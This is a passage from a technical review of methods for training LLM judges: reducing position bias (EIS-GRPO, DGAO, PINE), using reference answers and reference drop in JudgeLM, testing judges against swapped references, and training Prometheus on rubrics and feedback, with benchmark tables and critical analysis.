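In the earlier example, the judge was right in 12 of 16 judgments with the better answer first and in 4 of 16 with it second. Over all 32 judgments, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5. Leaving out the formatting reward, the advantages are:

| Judgment | Local | Joint | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
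| Better answer first, right | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
| Better answer first, wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Better answer second, right | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Better answer second, wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

The joint term matters most when position completely determines the verdict. If the judge always picks the first answer, all 16 judgments are right in one order and all 16 are wrong in the other. The local advantages are then zero, so the judge learns nothing from plain GRPO. The joint advantages are +1 and −1, so training still pushes the judge away from the wrong verdicts.

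The formula doesn't reward agreement itself. If all 32 judgments are wrong, every advantage is zero, so training neither reinforces nor corrects a consistently wrong judge.

To test the method, the researchers trained CompassJudger-7B, an existing judge, on about 10,000 pairs. The table also includes results on ReasoningJudgeBench, their own set of 1,483 pairs. Each cell gives consistent accuracy followed by consistency, in percent.

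| Training | JudgeBench | ReasoningJudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting judge | 49.1 / 68.9 | 37.7 / 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 42.9 / 62.9 | 33.0 / 57.1 |
| DPO | 46.6 / 68.3 | 38.8 / 69.7 |
| GRPO, balanced orders | 52.0 / 73.4 | 41.3 / 75.5 |
| GRPO, both orders, twice the training time | 51.7 / 77.7 | 42.0 / 78.0 |
| Joint advantage only | 49.1 / 69.4 | 38.0 / 68.6 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 / 81.1 | 45.0 / 80.5 |

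The supervised and DPO judges learned from judgments by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and neither clearly improved on the starting judge. DPO left consistency almost unchanged, while all the GRPO versions with a local advantage raised it. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the algorithm.

The closest control for the order term is GRPO trained on both orders as separate prompts. EIS-GRPO beat it on consistency by 3.4 and 2.6 points, and on consistent accuracy by 5.1 and 3.0 points, in half the training time. This is fairly good evidence that linking the orders helps, but the margins are small for benchmarks of this size.

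They also depend on the number of sampled judgments. With 16 judgments per pair instead of 32, EIS-GRPO reached 40.9% consistent accuracy and 74.9% consistency on ReasoningJudgeBench, slightly below balanced GRPO with 32 judgments.

The joint advantage alone barely changed the starting judge. *J4R* explains that right judgments in the harder order get too little credit because they are scored against the many right judgments in the easier one. In the example, they get +1.00 instead of +1.73. That could slow learning, but it doesn't fully explain why the judge learned almost nothing.

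EIS-GRPO also raised the share of pairs judged wrong in both orders, from 19.7% to 24.3% on JudgeBench and from 30.9% to 35.5% on ReasoningJudgeBench. These shares are consistency minus consistent accuracy, since the judges in this test couldn't declare ties. About 62% of the net reduction in flips turned into right verdicts, which is better than the roughly even split in J1's large test.

If the judge runs only once per pair, the gain is much smaller than the gain in the table. Averaged over both orders, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 66.3% on JudgeBench and from 53.4% to 54.8% on ReasoningJudgeBench. The training mostly turned order-dependent verdicts into stable ones and only slightly improved the judge's ability to find the better answer.

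The consistency gains extend to new material. The training questions came from a maths dataset and the reading-comprehension dataset ReClor, with answers by Qwen and Llama models. Most of the test questions came from elsewhere, and OpenAI models wrote the answers. However, 289 of the ReasoningJudgeBench pairs use other questions from ReClor, and the prompt format stayed the same.

Accuracy fell on tasks other than reasoning, from 83.3% to 77.8% on HHH, a benchmark of helpful and harmless chat answers, and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long-form answers. A version that started from a general Qwen model improved on both, so the loss seems to come from specializing a judge that was already good at chat. The researchers didn't report consistency for the trained judges on these tasks.

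J4R did well for a judge of its size. Its average consistent accuracy over three reasoning benchmarks was 50.4%, against 46.1% for the best other judge with up to 14 billion parameters and 51.8% for the best with 32 billion. But OpenAI's o1, a general reasoning model from 2024, scored 76.6% with only a prompt. It was also more consistent than J4R on ReasoningJudgeBench, at 87.5%. If a developer can afford a stronger model, that will probably help more than a better training objective.

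### Dual Group Advantage Optimization

*Towards Order Fairness* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to tasks other than judging. The models answer questions from retrieved documents, solve maths problems after seeing worked examples, or classify the sentiment of film reviews. The order of the documents or examples shouldn't affect the answer.

Their method, Dual Group Advantage Optimization (DGAO), puts each question into eight random orders and samples one answer for each. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The advantage combines two comparisons:

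*A* = *α* × (group mean − batch mean) + (1 − *α*) × (reward − group mean)

Each group contains the eight answers to one question, and each batch contains several groups. The first term favours questions that the model gets right in many orders, and the second favours right answers within a group. The algorithm then standardizes the advantages across the batch.

Chu and colleagues set *α* to 0.5 in their experiments. At that value, the group mean cancels, leaving an advantage of half of (reward − batch mean). A right answer then has the same advantage whether the model got the question right in one order or in all eight. The version they tested therefore rewards correctness relative to a batch-wide average and doesn't compare orders. One benefit over plain GRPO is that it still reinforces answers to a question that the model gets right in every order.

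The ablation removes each term in turn. On SearchQA, a document-based question set, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model gave its most common answer in 84.7% of orders with both terms, 80.3% without the first and 80.4% without the second. Because of the cancellation, these results support using a batch-wide average but don't isolate a benefit from rewarding stability.

In the main tests, which covered three models and five datasets, DGAO was more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning in all 15 combinations and more consistent in 14. Many of the gains were only a fraction of a point.

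In the same experiments, training on reordered copies reduced accuracy. The researchers fine-tuned the Llama model on all eight orders as separate examples, as swap augmentation does with two. Consistency on SearchQA rose from 81.2% to 86.5%, but accuracy fell from 58.7% to 56.3%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy fell from 22.9% to 14.4%.

To detect such cases, they measure how often the model gives its most common wrong answer. On GSM8K this rate rose from 37.6% to 46.9%. They conclude that making the model more consistent reduced its accuracy. Overfitting is another possible cause, since this model was trained on eight copies of every question for the same number of passes. Swapping the answer order didn't reduce the JudgeLM judges' accuracy in the small ablation, so the GSM8K result may not apply to judges.

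The evidence on new data is uneven. When given 32 documents per question, a model trained with five was still more accurate and slightly more consistent than the ordinary fine-tuned model. For transfer to other datasets, Chu and colleagues report consistency divided by accuracy. A higher ratio doesn't show that the model became more consistent, because the ratio also rises when accuracy falls. A model with 90% consistency scores 1.5 if it is right 60% of the time and 2.0 if it is right only 45%.

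### Removing order from the model

A developer can change how a judge processes the prompt instead of training it to ignore order. *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with PINE, a method that needs no training but requires access to the model's internals.

A normal language model processes each word using only the text before it, so the first answer affects how the model processes the second, but not the reverse. The model also encodes each word's position. PINE lets the model use each answer when processing the other, and it assigns the answers' positions by how relevant the model rates them, not by their order in the prompt. Word order within each answer stays the same. With these changes, swapping the answers provably can't change the output.

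On RewardBench, a collection of chat, safety and reasoning pairs, PINE raised the accuracy of Llama-3-70B from 76.0% to 77.4%. The judge always gave the same verdict in both orders but was still wrong on 22.6% of pairs. Its gain on reasoning pairs was much larger, from 78.9% to 87.6%. Most other models also improved, but Qwen-1.5-72B fell from 72.8% to 71.8%.

PINE took about twice as long as normal judging, so it saves no time over running the judge in both orders, but it may be more accurate. For Llama-3-8B, PINE reached 73.4% accuracy on the reasoning pairs, compared with 69.0% for combining the results from both orders.

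Chu and colleagues also tested PINE and found only 75.3% consistency on SearchQA. The proof implies 100% consistency if the method treats the documents as interchangeable, so their implementation or set-up probably differed from the original.

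## How does a judge learn to work with and without a reference answer?

A judge that gives the same verdict in both answer orders can still be wrong if it doesn't know the right answer. Developers can supply the missing knowledge by putting a reference answer, an example of a good answer to the question, in the prompt. But a judge trained only on prompts with a reference answer, or only on prompts without one, may do badly on the other kind. Zhu and colleagues address the lack of knowledge (knowledge bias) with reference support and the dependence on one prompt format (format bias) with reference drop.

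### The two prompts and the two techniques

JudgeLM's prompts with and without a reference answer are nearly identical. Both contain the question, the two answers and an instruction to score the answers on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. The version with a reference adds a block headed "Reference Answer" between the question and the first answer, and its scoring instruction begins with "Based on the reference answer".

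Reference support works as follows:

1. The researchers collect a reference answer for every training question.
2. GPT-4 judges each pair of answers again, this time with the reference in its prompt.
3. The judge trains on the prompt with the reference and learns to reproduce GPT-4's new scores and explanation.

The new verdicts were necessary because GPT-4 gave different scores and judgments for most samples once it had the reference. If the researchers had added references to the prompts but kept the old verdicts, the judge would have learned that references hardly matter.

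In the earlier example about technology firms, a judge without a reference gave the wrong answer 8 points and the mostly correct one 2. With a reference that listed Intel and AMD as semiconductor companies, a judge trained with reference support gave the wrong answer 3 points and the mostly correct one 8. But its explanation praised the better answer for classifying Zscaler correctly, even though that answer never mentions Zscaler and the classification appears only in the reference.

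Reference drop randomly selects some of the training samples with references and replaces each with the matching sample without a reference. The replacement has a shorter prompt and the verdict GPT-4 gave without the reference. The training set therefore stays the same size but contains both formats. Zhu and colleagues call reference drop a hyper-parameter (a setting the developer chooses), but their list of training settings doesn't include a drop rate.

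A developer could instead remove the reference from the prompt but keep the verdict that GPT-4 gave with the reference. Those verdicts are probably more accurate, so the judge might learn some of the missing facts. But it would often have to guess, because the verdict would depend on information that isn't in the prompt. The JudgeLM experiments don't include this variant.

### What happens when the format changes

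The ablation used the same small judge and 3,500 samples as the test of swap augmentation, but without swapping the answer order. All figures are percentages, except delta bias, which is in percentage points.

| Training prompts | Test prompts | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without references | Without | 75.87 | 73.45 | 19.83 | 6.72 | 13.11 |
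| With references | With | 80.15 | 81.23 | 11.55 | 7.22 | 4.33 |
| Without references | With | 73.09 | 67.75 | 29.44 | 2.81 | 26.63 |
| With references | Without | 75.69 | 73.40 | 20.89 | 5.71 | 15.18 |
| Reference drop | Without | 76.86 | 77.13 | 17.30 | 5.57 | 11.73 |
| Reference drop | With | 80.35 | 81.24 | 11.48 | 7.28 | 4.20 |

The agreement figures for the two kinds of test prompt probably aren't comparable. Zhu and colleagues don't specify whether each row uses the verdicts GPT-4 gave with the reference or without it. The natural choice is to score a judge that has the reference against the verdicts GPT-4 gave with it. In that case, the two judges behind the rise from 75.9% to 80.2% were scored against different sets of labels. Consistency and the position biases don't have this problem, because they depend only on the judge's own verdicts.

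Consistency was 7.8 points higher with references in both training and testing than without them. This gain is larger than the 5.4 points from swap augmentation in the same small setting, although reference support isn't aimed at position bias. References may help because position matters most when a judge can't tell which answer is better, and a reference often makes the difference clear.

Part of the gain may come from pairs that include the reference, because the researchers drew each pair from 12 answers and the reference was one of them. If all 12 were equally likely to be drawn, one pair in six includes it. On those pairs, a judge with the reference in its prompt only has to notice that one of the answers is identical to it. Even if this raised consistency on those pairs from the average of 73% to 100%, it would account for only about 4.4 points of the 7.8-point gain. The real share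 is probably smaller, because the reference is often clearly the better answer anyway.

A mismatch between training and test prompts hurts almost only the judge that never trained with references. When given references, it scored 7 points lower on agreement and 13.5 points lower on consistency than the judge trained with them. It was also less consistent than it was without references, and about 91% of its order-dependent verdicts favoured the first answer, up from 75%.

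When references were missing, a judge trained only with references did almost as well as one trained without them. Its agreement and consistency were within 0.2 points of the other judge's, but its delta bias was 2 points higher.

This doesn't fit the claim by Zhu and colleagues that judges perform poorly in both kinds of mismatch. Their example is a request for a sentence describing the Mona Lisa. One answer repeats itself and then drifts into advice about pets, while the other is short and names the painter. Without a reference, the judge trained with references gave the rambling answer 2 points and the short answer 1 point. The judge trained without references gave them 4 and 7. The averages suggest that such reversals were no more common than improvements.

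The asymmetry may arise because a judge trained with references has already seen every part of a prompt without one. A judge trained without references is not used to seeing a third text directly before the first answer, and may partly treat it as belonging to that answer. This would explain why the errors favour the first position. Moving the reference below both answers would test this guess.

References also lowered the consistency of the outside judges that Zhu and colleagues tested on the same pairs, from 74.8% to 55.4% for PandaLM, from 68.9% to 62.9% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.3% to 82.8% for Auto-J. So the problem extends beyond JudgeLM, and beyond fine-tuned judges, since GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose model.

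### What reference drop adds

Reference drop performed about the same as always training with references when prompts included a reference. When prompts had none, it raised consistency from 73.4% to 77.1% and agreement from 75.7% to 76.9%. This test gives no reason to drop references during training if the judge will always have one.

More surprisingly, the judge with reference drop also did better on prompts without references than the judge trained only on such prompts. Its consistency was 3.7 points higher, although it trained on fewer of them. Verdicts based on a reference may teach the judge more about which mistakes matter, and some of this could carry over to prompts without one. Chance differences between training runs could also explain the gain, since the table appears to give one run per setting.

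LLaMA-7B showed a similar result, so the improvement is less likely to be due to chance. Adding the two reference techniques to swap augmentation raised that model's agreement on prompts without references from 72.4% to 75.0%, and its consistency from 73.5% to 76.3%. With 100,000 training samples, however, the full method had lower agreement on prompts without references than plain training did. Mixing formats may therefore help most when the training set is small.

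References also make less difference to a well-trained judge. In the small ablation, the judge trained with reference drop was 4.1 points more consistent when the test prompts included references. For the released JudgeLM models, which were trained on far more data and with all three techniques, the gain was 0.9 points at 7 billion parameters, 2.2 at 13 billion and 1.0 at 33 billion.

References helped the largest judge most on questions with checkable answers. Its consistency rose from 84.1% to 87.9% on maths and from 88.6% to 91.4% on coding, but only from 92.4% to 92.8% on writing. These differences are uncertain because the validation set has only 250 maths questions and 201 coding questions, but the pattern is consistent with references supplying missing knowledge.

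### References buried in a longer text

In practice, the right answer may be somewhere in a retrieved document rather than in a standalone reference. To imitate this, Zhu and colleagues inserted each reference into a randomly chosen paragraph and gave the result to the 33-billion-parameter judge without further training. The first row below shows the same judge with no reference.

| Reference in the prompt | Agreement with GPT-4 | Consistency | Bias toward first | Bias toward second | Delta bias |
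|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.03 | 91.36 | 5.55 | 3.09 | 2.46 |
| Reference alone | 89.32 | 92.37 | 3.62 | 4.01 | 0.39 |
| In 50 words of other text | 87.78 | 92.35 | 3.00 | 4.65 | 1.65 |
| In 100 words | 87.69 | 91.84 | 2.62 | 5.54 | 2.92 |
| In 200 words | 86.77 | 90.48 | 2.70 | 6.82 | 4.12 |
| In 300 words | 86.25 | 89.26 | 3.13 | 7.61 | 4.48 |
| In 400 words | 85.59 | 89.00 | 2.98 | 8.02 | 5.04 |

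Agreement fell by less than 4 points, and the researchers conclude that JudgeLM is promising for this use. The judge could clearly still find and use many of the references, but from 200 words onwards it was less consistent than with no reference. At those lengths, a developer who cares about consistency would do better to leave the reference out or extract it first.

The change in format also brought back position bias, even though this judge had trained with swap augmentation. At 400 words, shifts toward the second answer were twice as common as with the reference alone, while shifts toward the first became slightly rarer. The small judge that had never trained with references shifted toward the first answer instead. So a fixed correction against one position wouldn't work for both judges, or even for this judge both with and without a buried reference.

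Random paragraphs only roughly approximate retrieved documents. They contain no competing answers to the question, whereas a real document might contain several. But the rest of a real document would be relevant, which could help the judge. This experiment changed only the test prompts. Developers could also train the judge on examples where the reference is buried in other text, as they do with examples where it is missing.

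### Judges that always train with references

In direct scoring, the judge has no second answer to compare, so a reference may matter more. JudgeLM can score a single answer by treating the reference as the first of two answers. The prompt already gives the reference a score of 10, and the judge fills in the score for the other answer, which is 7 in Zhu and colleagues' example.

In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained a judge for direct scoring and included a reference answer in every training sample. GPT-4 wrote two answers meant to deserve the top score of 5, and one of them became the reference. They reason that a reference lets the judge concentrate on assessing the given answer, instead of also having to work out the right one.

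They then trained the 7-billion-parameter judge without references and measured the Pearson correlation between its scores and GPT-4's. A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

| Test set | Trained with references | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| Own test set, criteria seen in training | 0.860 | 0.642 |
| Own test set, new criteria | 0.847 | 0.626 |
| Vicuna Bench, 80 chat prompts | 0.457 | 0.349 |

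Removing the references from training hurt the judge's performance more on all three tests than removing either the scoring rubric or the written feedback. The judge trained without references still did better than the Llama-2-Chat model it started from, which reached 0.485 on the first test.

Prometheus's test set probably exaggerates the value of references. GPT-4 wrote its answers and references in the same way as the training data, and each answer's correct score is the target score GPT-4 was writing to. An answer with a score of 5 therefore comes from the same process as the reference, which makes similarity to the reference an unusually good guide to the score. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation also fell by about a quarter on Vicuna Bench, where the answers come from other models.

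In their discussion of the ablation, Kim and colleagues don't specify whether the judge trained without references received them during testing. If it did, some of the loss comes from an unfamiliar format, as with JudgeLM. If it didn't, the loss also includes the effect of judging without the information they provide. JudgeLM's ablation separates these two effects, and the unfamiliar format alone made the judge less consistent.

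Prometheus is trained with references and never uses reference drop, but its training still helped when references were missing. Kim and colleagues had the judge score each answer separately, without a reference, on two sets of human preferences. On HHH, the benchmark of helpful and harmless answers, the 13-billion-parameter judge chose the preferred answer 79.2% of the time, compared with 73.8% for its starting model. On MT-Bench, it reached 57.7%, compared with 52.3%. The researchers didn't test the same pairs with references, which would have measured how much accuracy the judge loses without them.

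*Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor that can do both direct scoring and pairwise comparison. The training data for both tasks include reference answers, but the human-preference tests again leave them out. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter version and for Mistral-Instruct-7B, a general-purpose model from the family on which Prometheus 2 is based.

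| Test without references | Mistral-Instruct-7B | Prometheus 2, 7B |
|---|---|---|
| HHH | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| MT-Bench, ties excluded | 63.8 | 70.8 |
| Auto-J test set, ties excluded | 60.9 | 75.1 |
| MT-Bench, ties included | 53.8 | 50.5 |
| Auto-J test set, ties included | 53.9 | 55.0 |

Without references, the judge did much better than the general-purpose model at plain pairwise comparison, but the advantage shrinks or disappears when ties count. In the tests with ties, Kim and colleagues first score the answers separately to find the ties, so the result depends partly on direct scoring without a reference. Direct scoring may suffer more from the missing reference than pairwise comparison does. The evidence for this is weak, because a scale with only five scores can also produce too many or too few ties.

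Together with JudgeLM's ablation, these results suggest that developers should train judges with references if they can get them, even if the judge will sometimes work without them. Adding reference drop seems useful for small pairwise judges, but not necessary.

### When the reference contradicts what the judge knows

Zhu and colleagues also claim that a developer can change the judge's preferences by changing the reference, without retraining. In their example, someone shoots one of five birds on a tree. One answer is that four birds remain, and the other is that none do. With a reference stating that four remain, the judge gave the answers 10 points and 1 point. With a reference stating that the noise scared all the birds away, it gave them 3 and 10.

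The scores followed the reference, but the second explanation contradicted itself, first arguing that four birds would be left and then citing the reference for the opposite view. This is also an easy case, because both answers to the riddle are defensible. A reference that contradicts a fact the judge normally gets right would be a harder test.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 13 general-purpose models. It took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the right reference answer with a wrong one. In a random swap, the new reference is another answer of the same type from the same dataset. In a plausible swap, GPT-5 writes a wrong answer that someone might believe. For a question about the best goalkeeper at the 2006 World Cup, the right reference is Gianluigi Buffon. The random replacement is Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer,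 and the plausible one is the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann.

The judge then marks single answers as correct or incorrect according to the reference. With the Lehmann reference, it should accept "Lehmann" and reject "Buffon". A judge that always relied on its own knowledge would get both wrong and score 0%, while one that rejected every answer would score 50%.

The table shows accuracy with the original reference, then with the swapped one. SciQ contains science questions, and PopQA contains questions about people and other named things.

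| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 98.0 → 70.9 | 97.8 → 87.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 99.2 → 85.7 | 97.1 → 96.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.2 → 44.2 | 73.2 → 64.0 | 97.5 → 78.0 | 86.6 → 84.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.5 → 57.2 | 93.7 → 78.6 | 98.6 → 83.7 | 98.2 → 96.6 |
| Qwen-3-4B, reasoning version | 98.3 → 58.3 | 97.3 → 86.9 | 99.3 → 95.9 | 98.7 → 99.0 |
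| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 99.7 → 99.3 | 99.7 → 99.7 |

Most judges did much worse with swapped references, especially when the swaps were random and the questions were about science. Lee and colleagues suggest that SciQ covers stable facts that the models learned well, while PopQA is mostly "who" questions, which still make sense with another person's name. Plausible swaps, which are closer to the mistakes one would expect in a real reference, hurt performance far less.

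The researchers describe the weakness as common to all the judges, but GPT-5 lost no more than 2.8 points on any dataset. Size alone didn't help. After random swaps, for example, Qwen-2.5-32B had a larger drop than the 7-billion-parameter version on three of the four datasets.

The judges also failed in different ways. After random swaps on SciQ, GPT-4o correctly rejected 85.5% of the original answers but accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the new reference. It mostly rejected answers that weren't both true and consistent with the reference. Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 77% of the original answers even though the reference contradicted them. If these patterns carried over to pairwise comparison, GPT-4o would often give both answers low scores, while Qwen would prefer the answer that the reference marks as wrong.

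Even with the correct SciQ reference in its prompt, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, still accepted more than half of the plausible wrong answers. This is a good reason to train small judges to use references instead of just adding references to their prompts.

Further tests suggest that the drop in accuracy comes mainly from a conflict with the judge's stored knowledge. When Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, accuracy hardly changed, so the judges could do the task as long as the reference matched their own answer. The drop was larger when the new reference named a famous person, such as Elizabeth II, than when it named an obscure one. It was smaller for facts that change quickly, which models are less likely to have learned firmly.

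The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. The table shows how many points of accuracy it lost after the swap.

| Prompt | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | PopQA, random | PopQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| Explicit order to use only the reference | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples with swapped references | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
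| Reasoning before the verdict | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reasoning, majority of several attempts | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The explicit instruction helped in every column, but most of the problem remained. Reasoning improved results with plausible references but worsened them on the random SciQ swaps. In one case, the reference named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the reference was wrong and the answer should be Shere Khan, so it rejected an answer that matched the reference.

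None of the 13 models is a fine-tuned judge, so these results don't refute the claim about JudgeLM, but they do show that one riddle isn't enough to support it. JudgeLM's training could have made it more or less likely to follow a wrong reference. Its references were usually right, so it may have learned to trust them in all cases. But it may also have had little practice with references that contradict well-known facts. And if GPT-4 sometimes overrode a reference when labelling the training pairs, as GPT-4o did here, JudgeLM would have learned to do the same.

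Lee and colleagues suggest training judges on examples where they must set aside their own knowledge to reach the right verdict. For short factual answers, a developer could build these examples much like order-swapped copies, using a script that replaces the reference answer and changes the verdict to match. Open-ended answers would need new verdicts from a teacher model that follows references reliably.

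Whether this training is a good idea depends on the references. If they contain recent facts or reflect the developer's preferences, the judge should follow them. But a judge that always follows the reference turns every error in it into a wrong preference label. Zhu and colleagues' automated filter removes only obviously bad references and would miss many plausible mistakes, so a developer who trains a judge to follow references would need to check them more carefully.

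## What does training on scoring rubrics and written feedback add?

A rubric names the criterion and describes what earns each score. A reference answer doesn't specify which qualities matter, and these can differ between users. One may want answers that a child can read, while another may want answers formal enough to send to a manager. With a rubric in its prompt, a judge has less need to rely on a general idea of quality, which may include a preference for length or polish. Kim and colleagues built Prometheus, their 2023 direct-scoring judge, around this idea and also trained it to write feedback before giving a score.

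### Writing answers to fit a score

JudgeLM's teacher scored answers that already existed. For Prometheus, Kim and colleagues chose the score first and had GPT-4 write an answer to deserve it:

1. The researchers wrote 50 rubrics by hand.
2. GPT-4 saw four of these at a time, proposed new ones and paraphrased them. Ten rounds produced 1,000 rubrics.
3. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions for each rubric, each with a reference answer meant to deserve a 5.
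4. For each question, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, with feedback explaining the score.

This gave 100,000 samples, 20,000 for each score. Equal numbers keep the judge from learning that one score is the safest guess. Collected data are rarely this balanced. Balancing FLASK, an existing set of scored answers, left only 30,000 of 67,500 training samples because so many had a score of 5.

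GPT-4 also had to write each answer with as many sentences as the reference answer, so answers averaged about 200 tokens at every score. The judge therefore can't learn from these data that longer answers are better. But if the base model already prefers long answers, the data do little to correct that preference, because they contain few long, bad answers alongside short, good ones.

Here is an item from the test set, which has the same form as the training data. The wording is shortened.

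| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Can a non-expert understand the answer? |
| Score 1 | Full of jargon and incomprehensible to a non-expert |
| Score 3 | Fairly clear, but a non-expert could still struggle |
| Score 5 | Completely clear, with no reliance on jargon |
| Question | Explain photosynthesis to a middle school student |
| Reference answer | Compares plants to chefs whose ingredients are sunlight, water and carbon dioxide |
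| Answer to score | Describes a "biochemical reaction", with chloroplasts and chemical formulas |
| Feedback | The technical terms and formulas could confuse a non-expert, and a simple analogy would help |
| Score | 3 |

The real rubric also describes scores 2 and 4. Prometheus gave this answer a 3 too, with similar feedback, although it counted "oxygen" among the difficult words. GPT-4's feedback praises the answer for using analogies, but the answer contains none.

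A label in these data is right only if GPT-4 wrote an answer of the intended quality. When GPT-4 later scored such answers in the ordinary way, its scores correlated with the intended ones at only about 0.74, so either many answers were not of the intended quality or GPT-4 scored them unreliably. Prometheus predicted the intended scores better than GPT-4 did, with a correlation of about 0.85. But it may have partly learned how GPT-4 writes a deliberately mediocre answer, which is of little use for scoring answers from other models.

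### What the rubric and the feedback each contribute

Kim and colleagues removed one component at a time from the 7-billion-parameter judge's training. The figures are Pearson correlations of the judge's scores with the intended scores on the researchers' own test set and with GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench.

| Training | Own test set, seen rubrics | Own test set, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
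| Full | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without rubrics | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| None (Llama-2-Chat) | 0.485 | 0.463 | 0.175 |

Rubrics make little difference on criteria that the judge saw in training. GPT-4 wrote each question to fit its rubric, so the criterion can often be inferred from the question. On new criteria and on Vicuna Bench, training without rubrics lowered performance by 0.10, which suggests that rubrics help a judge adapt to unfamiliar evaluations.

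Feedback shows nearly the opposite pattern. Removing it lowered the correlation by 0.17 to 0.19 on the researchers' own test set but by only 0.04 on Vicuna Bench. With 320 answers, a correlation of this size has a sampling error of about 0.04, so the benefit outside the researchers' test set is uncertain. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 wrote each training answer and its feedback together. GPT-4 could therefore describe in the feedback the faults it had just put into the answer, and a judge that learns to look for such faults does well on other answers made the same way.

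Writing reasons before scores didn't improve JudgeLM's agreement with GPT-4 in an ablation, which is another reason for caution. But the two experiments differ in more than one way. Prometheus without feedback never learned to explain its scores, while JudgeLM learned to explain them afterwards.

The researchers tested whether a judge needs many rubrics by training a 13-billion-parameter model on the 30,000 FLASK samples, which use only 12 broad rubrics, such as factuality and readability.

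| 13-billion-parameter model | Own test set, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat, untrained | 0.450 | 0.211 | −0.020 | 0.265 |
| Trained on 12 rubrics | 0.454 | 0.307 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Prometheus, 1,000 rubrics | 0.860 | 0.466 | 0.473 | 0.467 |

The strongest evidence for many rubrics, in the first column, comes from a test set built like Prometheus's training data. On MT-Bench the gap between the two models is only 0.06, and on FLASK the model with 12 rubrics scores higher because it trained on that dataset. The models also differ in their questions, who wrote the answers and the number of samples. I think this is moderate evidence for training on varied data, but it's unknown how much of the benefit comes from the rubrics themselves.

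Training on the broad rubrics also did some harm. On HHH, it lowered the model's accuracy from 73.8% to 67.4%.

### What a test on unseen rubrics measures

The unseen-rubric test differs less from the seen-rubric test than its name suggests. Kim and colleagues produced its 50 new rubrics by the same process as the training rubrics, and checked that the wording of the two sets overlapped little. Both tests use new questions, so comparing them mainly isolates the effect of a new criterion. The 7-billion-parameter judge did 0.013 worse on the unseen rubrics.

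The correlation fell by another 0.39 on Vicuna Bench. Kim and colleagues favour the explanation that its questions are short, while Prometheus was trained on long, detailed ones. But the answers also come from four ordinary chat models instead of from GPT-4 writing to a target score, and the correct score is now the one GPT-4 gave when it judged the answer. The scores may also be less evenly spread, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

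Unreliable labels can't explain the drop, because GPT-4's scores on Vicuna Bench correlated at 0.925 with its own scores from other runs. So the judge handles a new criterion well if everything else is familiar, and a developer who reads only the unseen-rubric result would badly overestimate how well it works on other material.

### Agreement with human raters

The best-known result for Prometheus is a correlation of 0.897 with human raters, compared with 0.882 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for GPT-3.5. This result comes from only 45 items, each with its own rubric. With so few items, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so the result doesn't show that Prometheus agrees with human raters more closely than GPT-4 does. Some of the items also came from the researchers' own test set.

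The sample contained no coding or maths questions, which matters because Prometheus can misjudge code. In one of the researchers' examples, a C++ program was supposed to count how often one word occurs in a file, but it overwrote the word it was looking for and so counted every word. GPT-4 identified the error and gave the program 3 points, while Prometheus praised the program as correct and gave it 5.

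The human raters also compared the written feedback and preferred Prometheus's to GPT-4's 58.6% of the time. They rejected Prometheus's feedback mainly for being too critical, and GPT-4's mainly for being too general.

In 2024, Kim and colleagues published a larger comparison in the Prometheus 2 paper, using 2,000 FLASK answers with human scores. The correlation with those scores was 0.449 for the original 13-billion-parameter Prometheus and 0.679 for a newer GPT-4. Prometheus 2 reached 0.545 with 7 billion parameters and 0.555 in a larger version based on Mixtral-8x7B. These figures are a better guide to the gap with GPT-4 than the results on the 45 items.

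### Prometheus 2: from scores to comparisons

Direct scoring and pairwise comparison need different training samples, but the researchers could build the comparison set from the scoring set. Each of the 20,000 questions already had five answers with five different scores, which makes ten pairs per question and 200,000 comparisons in total. In each pair, the answer with the higher intended score was labeled the better one. GPT-4 was given this label and only had to write new feedback comparing the two answers.

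The verdicts contain no position bias because no teacher chose between the two answers. The researchers also arranged the pairs so that A and B each win 100,000 times. However, two answers to the same question never share a score, so the training data contain no ties.

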